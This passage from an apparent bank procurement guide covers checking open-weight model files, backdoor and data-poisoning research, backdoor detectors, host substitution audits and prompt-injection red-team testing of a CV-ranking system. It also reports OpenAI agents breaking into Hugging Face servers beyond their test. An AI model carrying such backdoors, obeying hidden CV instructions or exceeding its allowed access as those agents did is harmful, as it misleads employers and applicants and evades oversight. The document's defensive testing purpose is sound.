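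An intruder who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash next to it, so the bank should get the hash it compares against from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website or a written reply to a question. It may have to ask the developer, because the EU's Model Documentation Form marks this evidence for the authorities only. If the developer doesn't answer, the bank should still compute a hash on the day it downloads the model. The bank can use that hash later to check that nobody has altered its copy, though not to confirm where the file came from.

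A cryptographic signature adds evidence of who released the model's files. The developer has a pair of matching keys, keeping one secret and publishing the other. It lists the hashes of all the files in a document called a manifest and uses the secret key to compute a signature from it. The bank checks the signature with the public key, then computes the hashes of the files it received and compares them with the manifest. If both checks succeed, someone with the developer's secret key signed exactly these files.

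The person who signed the model might not be the developer. Someone who stole the developer's secret key could sign anything, and an impostor could publish their own public key under the developer's name. The bank therefore needs to get the public key from a source it trusts, just as it does with a hash.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, tested this kind of check on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Their program compares the model's files with a manifest signed by the publisher before letting anyone load the model. It accepted the clean model and rejected a copy in which the researchers had planted a backdoor. They acknowledge that it would also accept a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

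Developers have been able to sign models since at least April 2025, when the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a signing tool. But the bank still can't count on finding a signature in 2026. Without one, it would follow Microsoft and Nvidia's advice to record the model's integrity as an open risk. Perhaps few users check signatures anyway, judging by the code examined in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*.

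### File formats and scans

A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a model in the computer's memory, and an attacker can add their own instructions. A safetensors file stores only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so a program that opens it has nothing to execute. If candidate B's developer offers both formats, the bank should take safetensors. If there is only a Pickle file, the bank can convert it to safetensors on a machine that has no network connection and holds no data.

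A safe format protects the bank only from code inside the weights file. The fake Privacy Filter did its damage through a separate script that users ran to start the model. Some models also come with their own program code, which loading software will run if an engineer permits it. The bank should refuse permission or have someone read the code first. Plain text files can also be used in an attack. One such file is the chat template, which arranges the operator's instructions and the user's text before the model reads them. Earlier work from the same group as *BadEngram* showed how to hide a backdoor's instructions there. The bank should therefore hash every file in the repository.

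Scanners look for dangerous commands in model files, but they miss some. Tech Jacks Solutions describes a case called nullifAI, in which attackers compressed malicious files in a way that may have got them past PickleScan, a widely used scanner. Help Net Security reports that F5 Labs warns that scanning by a repository "should not be treated as a guarantee of safety".

A published scan result can also be out of date. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, publishes a scan record for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with separate entries for code that runs when the file opens, for backdoors and for threats while the model is running. It last scanned the model on 21 November 2025, so the result would not apply to any files the developer changed after that date. The bank should run its own scan on the files it has stored, and repeat it when the scanner improves.

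### Recording the result in an AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into an AI system. If a developer announces a flaw in a model, or an attacker turns out to have poisoned it, the bank can search its lists and find out within minutes whether it uses that model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for software inventories, both have fields for models and datasets, so the bank doesn't need to invent its own format. For many open-weight models, though, the bank will still have to find the facts and compile the list itself. The following entries would be enough for candidate B.

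| Entry | What the bank would record |
|---|---|
| Publisher | The developer's legal name, the repository's address, and how the bank confirmed that they belong together |
| Version | The full commit identifier and the download date |
| Files | The name, format and SHA-256 hash of every file, including scripts and templates |
| Signature | Valid, invalid or absent, and where the bank got the public key |
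| Earlier models | Any model from which the developer made this one, or "not disclosed" |
| Training data | The developer's public summary, if there is one, and its gaps |
| Software | Versions of the libraries that load and run the model |
| Scans | Tool, version, date and result |
| The bank's own changes | Any conversion, compression or fine-tuning, with new hashes |

The last entry is easy to forget. If the bank compresses candidate B to fit on its machines, the files change and no longer match the developer's hashes. A record of what the bank did, with hashes from before and after, links the compressed files to the original. Downloading a version that a stranger has already compressed is riskier. After the fake Privacy Filter, investigators found six more repositories with a similar malicious script. Five of them had "GGUF" in their names, a format often used to share compressed models.

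### Whether the Hugging Face breach affected stored models

All of this assumes that the repository still contains what the developer uploaded. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents mentioned earlier broke into Hugging Face's systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their entry into the production systems to 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face informed its users three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which explains that the attack began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The company had found "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are demonstration apps), and had verified its own published software. It was still assessing whether the attack had affected any partner or customer data. As a precaution, it recommended that users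 replace their access tokens, which programs use like passwords, and review recent activity on their accounts. It didn't advise anyone to delete models or download them again.

Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain tasks and solutions from cybersecurity tests. The attack did not affect any other customer-facing models, datasets or packages.

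However, the agents had gained more power than they seem to have used. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that they obtained permission to change Hugging Face's source code. A review found no unauthorised changes, and the published software matched its expected hashes. noze mentions no such comparison for the models uploaded by users. In August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, added that the agents had run their own code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

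The agents probably did not alter the stored models. They were looking for test solutions, and none of the later details contradicts Hugging Face's finding that the models were unchanged. But most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, which would have lost users if it had found tampering, and no outside forensic analysis had confirmed the July account when noze wrote about it. The bank can check candidate B without relying on any investigation if the developer published a hash somewhere other than Hugging Face, or if a colleague has a copy from before 9 July, by comparing the model with either one.

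### Why an authentic file may still be unsafe

A matching hash shows that the bank has what the publisher released, but not that the release is harmless. The publisher may have planted a backdoor or trained on data that somebody else poisoned.

A backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that a trigger sets off, can be added to a model cheaply. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* describes how the security company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, in October 2026 or shortly before. It used 625 examples of a model working with software tools. In 125 of them, a trigger phrase followed the user's request, and the model responded by fetching and running code from an outside address. Training took about two and a half hours and cost about $8. The company then connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The model ran the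 attacker's code in all 50 tests with the trigger and chose the correct tool in all 50 tests without it.

Fifty tests are too few to show that the backdoor had no side effects. If the altered model made a mistake in 5% of ordinary requests, it would still have about an 8% chance of handling all 50 correctly. The model was also small, and ProjectDiscovery sells security testing. But the experiment shows that a modified model can pass an ordinary trial and still contain a backdoor. In the CV system, an attacker could activate it without access to the bank, since anyone can put a phrase in a CV.

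ProjectDiscovery altered a finished model, but an attacker could also put poisoned documents on websites for a developer to collect as training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment on how many documents this would take. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. ProjectDiscovery found its own results consistent with this. On its smallest model, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 made the backdoor work in 75% to 98% of triggered tests.

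The same number might not work for every model. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one, such as favouring certain applicants, might need more examples. The leading commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. If 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each were enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like the hypothetical candidate B, the poison would make up one token in 60 million, too little for a developer to find by reading samples of its data.

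Fogel and colleagues studied how little of a model an attacker has to change. Some new models have a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that they look up when certain sequences of words appear. A small set of other parameters controls how those values enter the model's calculations. The researchers altered only these controlling parameters in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 0.019% of its 176 billion, to train the model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise.

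| Test set | Requests | Harmful answers without the trigger | Harmful answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 115 | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| AdvBench | 50 | 0.0% | 64.0% |

The researchers trained a separate copy for each test set. A person who reviewed all 165 triggered answers disagreed with the automated scoring in two cases. On 100 harmless factual questions, the altered model got 84% right and the original 87%, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a much smaller model built for the experiment, whose memory table the researchers could also alter, the backdoor worked 96.6% of the time.

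The attack on the large model failed in about half of the attempts on HarmBench, and the researchers tested only one commercially developed model with a memory of this kind. They say they wanted to show that such a backdoor is possible, not to measure how common it is. This is a reason for the bank to check every part of a model, because comparing only the main weights would have missed this change.

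A backdoor's trigger can be a concept rather than a specific phrase. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models with one small fine-tune each. The models had to recognise the trigger concept from many small cues. In recruitment, the trigger could be any CV that reads like a former auditor's. AISLE notes that such triggers are harder to train, since the model may learn the wrong cue, but when they work there is no suspicious phrase to search for.

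Where the bank gets its model therefore matters more than how carefully it checks the download. A hash comparison would catch a doctored copy of candidate B passed off as the original, but not a doctored fine-tune that someone publishes openly as their own work, because the download would match what that person released. The bank should get candidate B from its original developer and do any fine-tuning itself, even if a stranger's fine-tuned version ranks CVs slightly better.

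### What backdoor detectors can find

A detector tries to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Microsoft published research towards a practical one for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). OffSeq's *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* describes three signs that the scanner looks for:

- The model processes a trigger phrase in an unusual pattern, separately from the words around it, and its answers become less varied.
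- A poisoned model tends to memorise its poisoned examples, so the scanner can sometimes get it to repeat them, including the trigger.
- Approximate versions of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner doesn't need to retrain the model or know what the backdoor does. But the bank could use it only on candidate B, because the scanner has to examine the model's internal calculations. The signs it looks for suggest which backdoors it would miss. If the trigger is a concept, the model has no phrase to repeat. If poisoning has taught the model to mark down every graduate of one university, there is no trigger, and the bank would have to find the problem by comparing scores for otherwise identical CVs. A backdoor confined to a model's memory may or may not leave the same pattern, and the bank would have to test such models to find out.

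Before the bank relies on a clean result, it needs to know from the detector's supplier what share of backdoored models the detector misses and what share of clean models it wrongly flags. In an invented example, a detector misses 10% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, the detector would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 1,998, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. A clean result would reduce the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

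The real rates may also differ from the supplier's, depending on which backdoors the supplier tested. A detector that finds 90% of backdoors triggered by fixed phrases may find almost none of those triggered by concepts, so the bank should ask which kinds the supplier tried. For a system in tier 3, a clean scan is useful but can't replace limits on what the model is allowed to do.

### Whether a host is running the model it sells

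The bank can't hash candidate A. If it buys access through a reseller, the reseller might also run something cheaper than the model it advertises. It could compress the model by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which cuts the memory needed for the weights to a quarter and slightly changes the answers. It could also substitute a smaller model or an older version. The customer's bill would show the same model name in each case.

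A customer can check for a substituted model by asking the same question many times and comparing how often each answer appears. A single answer isn't enough, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently twice, but the frequency of each answer stays stable. For instance, models asked for a random number return some numbers more often than others, and the most frequent numbers differ between models. Suppose that in 100 attempts the intended model would answer 42 about 40 times and a cheaper one about 10 times. A statistical test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed between the answers received and those of the intended model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers of this kind, which cost very little to collect.

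*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested a similar method for relays, which are services that resell access to other companies' models. It covered all 240 possible substitutions among 16 models. Each audit used 250 requests, 50 for each of five questions. The method clearly separated honest service from complete substitution, even between models from the same family, such as two versions of Claude. The hardest case was a model called hy3 served as GLM-5.3, which produced weaker evidence than most but could still be distinguished from honest service.

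A dishonest reseller could make detection harder by substituting the cheaper model only some of the time. If it did so for one request in ten, about 5,000 of the bank's 50,000 CVs would go to the wrong model, but only 25 of the 250 answers in an audit would come from it. Honest hosts also differ in hardware and settings, so a test sensitive enough to detect a few odd answers might wrongly flag an honest host.

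*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. Its method adjusts for how much randomness the host uses, counts the answers that are still very unlikely to have come from the claimed model, and compares that count with those from a range of honest set-ups. On 26 honest services offering models from two families, false alarms stayed within the chosen limit every time. The method detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents. The researchers scored the answers on their own machines, presumably with a copy of the real model. The method would therefore suit a bank that rents candidate B from a cloud company better than one that uses a closed model.

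Both of these audits, from October 2026, measure how well a method works, not how many commercial services cheat. An older audit by Gao and colleagues did examine what services were selling. According to *One Token Is Enough*, it found that a third of the services it tested for Meta's Llama models deviated from the published weights. That figure is now out of date, and the deviations were not necessarily fraud, since some services may have compressed the model openly and others may have used different settings.

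If the bank buys candidate A through a reseller, it can send the same few hundred questions to the reseller and to the provider's own API and compare the answers. It should use an ordinary account and questions that look like its normal traffic, because a reseller that recognised an audit could pass those requests to the real model. If the bank buys directly from the provider, it has no independent source to compare with, so it can only record candidate A's answers on the day it finishes its assessment and repeat the questions every week. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm about once every two years. A real alarm would show that something had changed, but not whether the provider had replaced the model, compressed it or adjusted a filter. The bank would have to ask the provider, citing the contract clause on model changes if it had obtained one.

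Stronger evidence would have to come from the host's hardware. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of the software running on it, which can include the hash of the model it has loaded. According to *One Token Is Enough*, earlier research turned to attestation because simple comparisons of answers fail when the answers of honest services also vary. Attestation would give the bank something close to a hash for a hosted model, but only if the host agrees to provide it.

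## Testing how the model withstands attack in its application

A genuine, unaltered model can still follow an instruction hidden in a CV. To find out how often that would happen, the bank has to attack its own system and count the successes. The attack success rate depends heavily on how skilled the attackers are, how often they can try, and which safeguards and tools surround the model.

### Writing the test plan

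The plan should start from what an attacker wants. For the CV system, the most likely attacker is an applicant who hides an instruction in their CV to raise its rank. This person controls one document, doesn't know what instructions the bank gives the model, and learns the outcome only from an invitation or a rejection. The bank should also test whether an attacker could make the system invite someone it had ranked low, or e-mail one applicant's details to another. These aims are rarer but would do more harm.

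The bank then has to define a successful attack before anyone sees a result, because testers who decide afterwards will be tempted to excuse awkward cases. It could invent a plainly unqualified applicant, hide an instruction in the CV, and put it in a pile with 200 ordinary ones. The attack succeeds if the CV reaches the top 20. The bank should also run the same CV without the instruction just as often, to check that it never gets there.

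A looser definition of success would make the test unreliable, because models score the same CV slightly differently each time. If the bank counted every rank better than the best of 20 clean runs as a success, chance alone would produce one about once in 21 attempts, which would hide a true rate of 1%.

Where possible, ordinary software should judge whether an attack succeeded, for example by checking the log of a dummy mailbox. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that models used as graders can also be fooled, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

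The test itself has five steps:

1. Give a fixed set of hidden instructions to the bare model, with only a short request to rank the CVs.
2. Give the same set to the whole application, with the bank's real instructions, filters and tools, but a dummy mailbox and invented applicants.
3. Have people and an attacking program revise the instructions that failed, and try them again on the whole application.
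4. Repeat each attempt several times, because the model may respond differently to the same input.
5. Count every attempt, including the failures, and keep the records.

The bank should record the model's exact version and settings, its own instructions to the model, the filters in use, every test CV and every answer. Without these records, it can't repeat the test after a change or show a regulator what it did. It should also restrict access to the attacks that worked, and run any attacking program without an internet connection, since OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

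### Why a model's score does not carry over to an application

An attack that fails in one application may work in another, because the model reads the attack's hidden text together with that application's instructions and tool descriptions.

Attack success rates can differ greatly between applications. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested attacks on an undefended agent in three simulated applications. The attacks took over the agent 58% of the time in the chat service Slack, 19% in a banking application and 0% in an office workspace. A buyer who had seen only the office result would have thought the agent safe. The bank can't rely on the banking figure either, because ranking applicants is a different task.

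Safeguards can matter even more. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports how often attacks succeeded when the model controlled a web browser in its "thinking" mode, in which it works through a problem before answering. Attackers succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's additional safeguards and in 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. At those rates, about 32 in every 100 hostile CVs would succeed without the safeguards, and one in every 200 with them. A salesperson could truthfully quote either figure for the same model. The bank would have to ask whether the safeguards also protect customers who use the API, or only people who use Anthropic's own browser product.

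The system card for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shows that the success of attacks depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack the model in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

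Turning off a model's thinking mode can raise or lower the attack success rate. With safeguards on, turning thinking off reduced successful browser attacks on Opus 4.8 to zero. But *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on the open-weight model Kimi K2 succeeded more often without thinking (35%) than with it (30%). The bank should therefore test with the settings it will use.

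An application can also be safer than its model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attacks to try to extract secrets from nine defended set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was a check in ordinary program code, which examined each answer before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

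The bank could build a similar check for its mailbox, a short program that sends a message only if it is addressed to the applicant concerned and matches an approved template. This would probably stop leaks by e-mail, but it wouldn't protect the ranking, because a score of 92 looks the same whether the applicant deserved it or obtained it by trickery.

This is why the plan tests both the bare model and the whole application. If hidden instructions worked in 8% of attempts on the bare model and 0.5% on the application, the bank would know that its own controls provided most of the protection and that it shouldn't loosen them. The bank should also count how many honest CVs its filters reject. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of 50,000 applications a year, it would turn away 500 people, perhaps including security specialists who list prompt injection among their skills.

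### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses a prepared list of attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes the attack based on how the system responds. Developers can easily prepare a system for a fixed list, sometimes without meaning to, because the same public attacks end up in training data and filters.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed how misleading fixed tests can be. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, which trains a model further to resist injected instructions, succeeded 2% of the time in a fixed test and 96% in the adaptive one. Two other defences rely on the wording around the outside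 text, either marking which text the model should trust or repeating the operator's request at the end. Attacks on these succeeded as little as 1% of the time in fixed tests and more than 95% in adaptive ones.

Separate filters did little better. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and adaptive attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. People were the most effective attackers. On a selected group of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while participants in an online competition, taken together, succeeded in all.

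These figures don't predict what would happen to the CV system. The researchers were testing whether a defence could be broken at all, so they used plenty of computing power and, in some tests, showed the attacker how confident the filter was. An applicant has neither advantage. Most applicants who try this will probably paste in a sentence they found online, and a fixed test is a fair measure of how the system handles those attempts. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. The bank still needs the adaptive test because one determined applicant could find a more effective attack and share it.

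Other researchers have found the same pattern, though not always to the same degree. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a team led by Zhan broke eight published defences in 2025, with success rates above 50% against each. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences, including MetaSecAlign, on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Counting only the most successful attack of each type against each defence, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and adaptive ones 41.8%. Adaptive attacks succeeded no more than 50% of the time against any of the defences that had done best against fixed attacks. That is far below the 96% Nasr and colleagues reached, probably because both the models and the attackers differed. Because "we tested with adaptive attacks" can describe such different tests, the bank should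 ask a provider how strong the attacker was and how many attempts it had.

Attackers are also improving. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) used increasingly capable models as attackers, ending with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The defending models resisted less well as the attacker became more capable. Across 80 scenarios, an existing attack tool broke 2, while one of the researchers' own adaptive attackers broke 6 with at most 25 attempts at each. If a bank tested its system in early 2026 with the best attacking model of the time, the result would already somewhat overstate how well the system resists current attacks.

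At least one defence has held up against an attacker who adapts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* also tested Progent, which works outside the model and limits what an agent's tools may do. Fixed attacks succeeded in 4.2% of attempts against it and an adaptive attack in 2.6%. The researchers wrote the adaptive attack by hand and tried only one design, and they call the contrast with other defences suggestive rather than conclusive. But the result fits the earlier finding that controls in ordinary code hold up better than a model's own judgement.

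The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has shown how to run an adaptive test fairly. With Britain's AI Security Institute, it tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that the testers developed new attacks on a random selection of tasks and then measured them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the best existing one. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, so the testers had not needed to know much about their target. The percentages are out of date, but the bank can copy the method by developing attacks on some vacancies and measuring them on others.

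### How many attempts are enough

Even if none of the bank's 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the highest rate that would still produce no successes 5% of the time, which is just under 1% for 300 attempts. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, 3/n is a good approximation of this upper limit whenever no attempt succeeds. A single success in the 300 attempts would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

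Even if each attack has only a 1% chance of success, at least one is likely to succeed when there are enough of them. Suppose a trick spreads on social media and 100 of the 2,000 CVs for a popular vacancy contain hidden instructions, a bad case with about 50 times the share that the hireEZ data implied. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. In a more ordinary year with 50 such CVs, the chance would still be about 39%.

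| True success rate | Chance that at least one of 100 hostile CVs succeeds | Attempts without a success needed to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95% | About 100 |
| 1% | 63% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 3,000 |
| 0.05% | 5% | About 6,000 |

Using the model for 6,000 attempts is cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per attempt, using the model would cost about $340 in total. Most of the test's expense is the time people spend inventing attacks that differ from one another.

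Those differences matter because the formula assumes independent attempts. If the bank wrote 30 instructions and ran each one ten times, it would have 300 attempts but only 30 different attacks. An instruction the model has ignored nine times will probably fail the tenth time too. If none of the 30 ever worked, the cautious upper limit for the share of such instructions that work is 3/30, or 10%.

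Repeated attempts to attack a model can be far from independent. In a test by the security company Gray Swan, very strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. They were lower probably because attacks succeed quickly in some situations but fail in others after almost any number of attempts. CAISI found something similar when it repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas independent attempts with a 57% chance of success would have brought it to almost 100%.

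CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates differed widely. The bank should therefore report a separate success rate for each of its three aims, because an average of 2% could hide a 6% rate for leaking applicants' details.

An attacker who learns from failures breaks the independence assumption in a more dangerous way. Each failure helps the attacker choose the next attempt, so the chance of success rises, and once an attack works, others can copy it. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, successes against several models came faster after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a strategy they could reuse. When the researchers reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If ten applicants copied an attack that works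 half the time, the chance that at least one would succeed is 99.9%, whereas a calculation based on a 1% success rate would have put it at about 10%.

The 3/n limit therefore applies only to attacks like the ones the bank tried, and not to new ones that a better attacker might find later.

The bank can make it harder for attackers to learn which tricks work by having a recruiter decide whom to invite. An applicant who gets an automatic invitation learns within minutes that a trick worked, whereas a recruiter's decision arrives later and depends on more than the ranking. But the bank can't stop people from practising outside its application. Anyone can open an account and try attacks on candidate A, if its provider doesn't notice. With candidate B, an attacker can download the same weights and practise in private without limit. The attacker can also read the model's reasoning, and *Scaling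 Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that attacks are stronger when the attacker can see it.

### Published results for current models

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed results on prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for a Gray Swan benchmark that gives an attacker up to 15 attempts.

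| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

The rate for Opus 5 was 0.2% with a single attempt. Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that its own models win, but another company built the benchmark, and an earlier generation of Claude models was also the hardest to attack in the public competition. The table is useful for choosing between hosted models, but the bank can't get a rate for CVs from it.

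The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result: no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, attackers could still succeed in up to about 2.3% of comparable scenarios by the 3/n rule. The article also notes that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

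Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Opus 5 released in September, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test included. Anthropic ran its agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. In the same group of tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model evaluated. A model can therefore become better at resisting prompt injection while becoming more willing to help a user do harm, so the bank shouldn't rely on one overall safety score to judge either risk.

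OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is harder to use. According to VentureBeat, it covers prompt injection in a single section, on known attacks against connectors, which link the model to outside services. It reports a robustness score for which higher is better, so a reader could miss that 95% from OpenAI means the same as 5% from a company that reports how often attacks succeed. The test is also fixed, because it uses known attacks.

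Models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The bank should therefore make its test CVs look real and submit them among ordinary applications.

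### What the public competitions add

In a public competition, hundreds of people with different ideas attack the same models for prize money, which is closer to real life than testing with a laboratory's own list of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American government institutes. After removing duplicates, they counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Participants tried to make an agent do something harmful, such as marking an urgent e-mail as read, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the action in its reply.

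Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, attackers succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted. The success rate was 4.8% against agents that called tools, which are the closest to the CV system, and 2.5% against coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn, because participants could read the whole conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for. An applicant would know much less. But the rates are too low for the bank's purpose, because most attacks counted as successful only if the model also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, whether or not it concealed it, which is nearly twice its headline rate. The higher figure is more relevant to the bank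 because a recruiter who sees only a ranked list would have no suspicious reply to notice.

The measured success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 varied with the test method. It was 0.5% across all attempts in the competition, 2.5% when the researchers replayed a selection of attacks that had worked on at least one model, and 4.7% for a single very strong attack in Gray Swan's separate test. If a bank records one of these rates without its source, it can't tell what the rate measures.

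A larger competition in 2025 had a similar outcome. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Attacks hidden in outside data worked more often than direct requests. The researchers then retried a selected set of the attacks. One attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so for nearly all of them on most models. The newest models resist attacks much better than those 22 did, but participants have so far broken every model in every competition.

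### Permission to test, and filters that distort the result

The bank needs the written permission discussed earlier before it sends attacks to candidate A. If it buys access through a reseller, it should get permission from both the reseller and the model's provider. If the bank runs candidate B on its own servers, it has no account that a provider could close. If it rents the servers, it should still check the cloud company's rules.

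Having permission to test an application doesn't turn off the model provider's filters. Claude Fable 5.2 blocks requests for penetration testing, meaning authorised attempts to break into a system, and for code that exploits vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security, when Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Anthropic answers with the older Opus 4.8 instead. A tester who didn't notice would record the older model's behaviour as Fable's. A CV with a hidden request for a better rank may not trigger this filter, but a request to help write such CVs might. The bank should therefore log which model answered each request, and use a different model, perhaps one on its own servers, to write the attacks.

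Organisations can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for access to Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards. That would suit a security team that needs help writing attacks. If the CV system will run on Fable, the final test should too, since the filters are part of what the bank is buying. Filters also change between versions. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, so a bank that relied on the older filter would need to test again.

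### Candidate B after fine-tuning or compression

Candidate B would probably be more vulnerable to begin with. Dziemian and colleagues found open-weight models generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT families. When they replayed the selected attacks, 53% worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Qwen, because more of the selected attacks had originally worked on weaker models, including Qwen itself. But attacks that had originally worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model at least 44% of the time, while none of those that had originally worked on Qwen worked on Opus 4.5.

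CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that CAISI's own evaluation found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones. Attackers sometimes tricked the DeepSeek models into sending phishing e-mails or handing over passwords. Some caution is reasonable because CAISI is an American agency comparing Chinese models with American ones, but the competition results are consistent with this finding.

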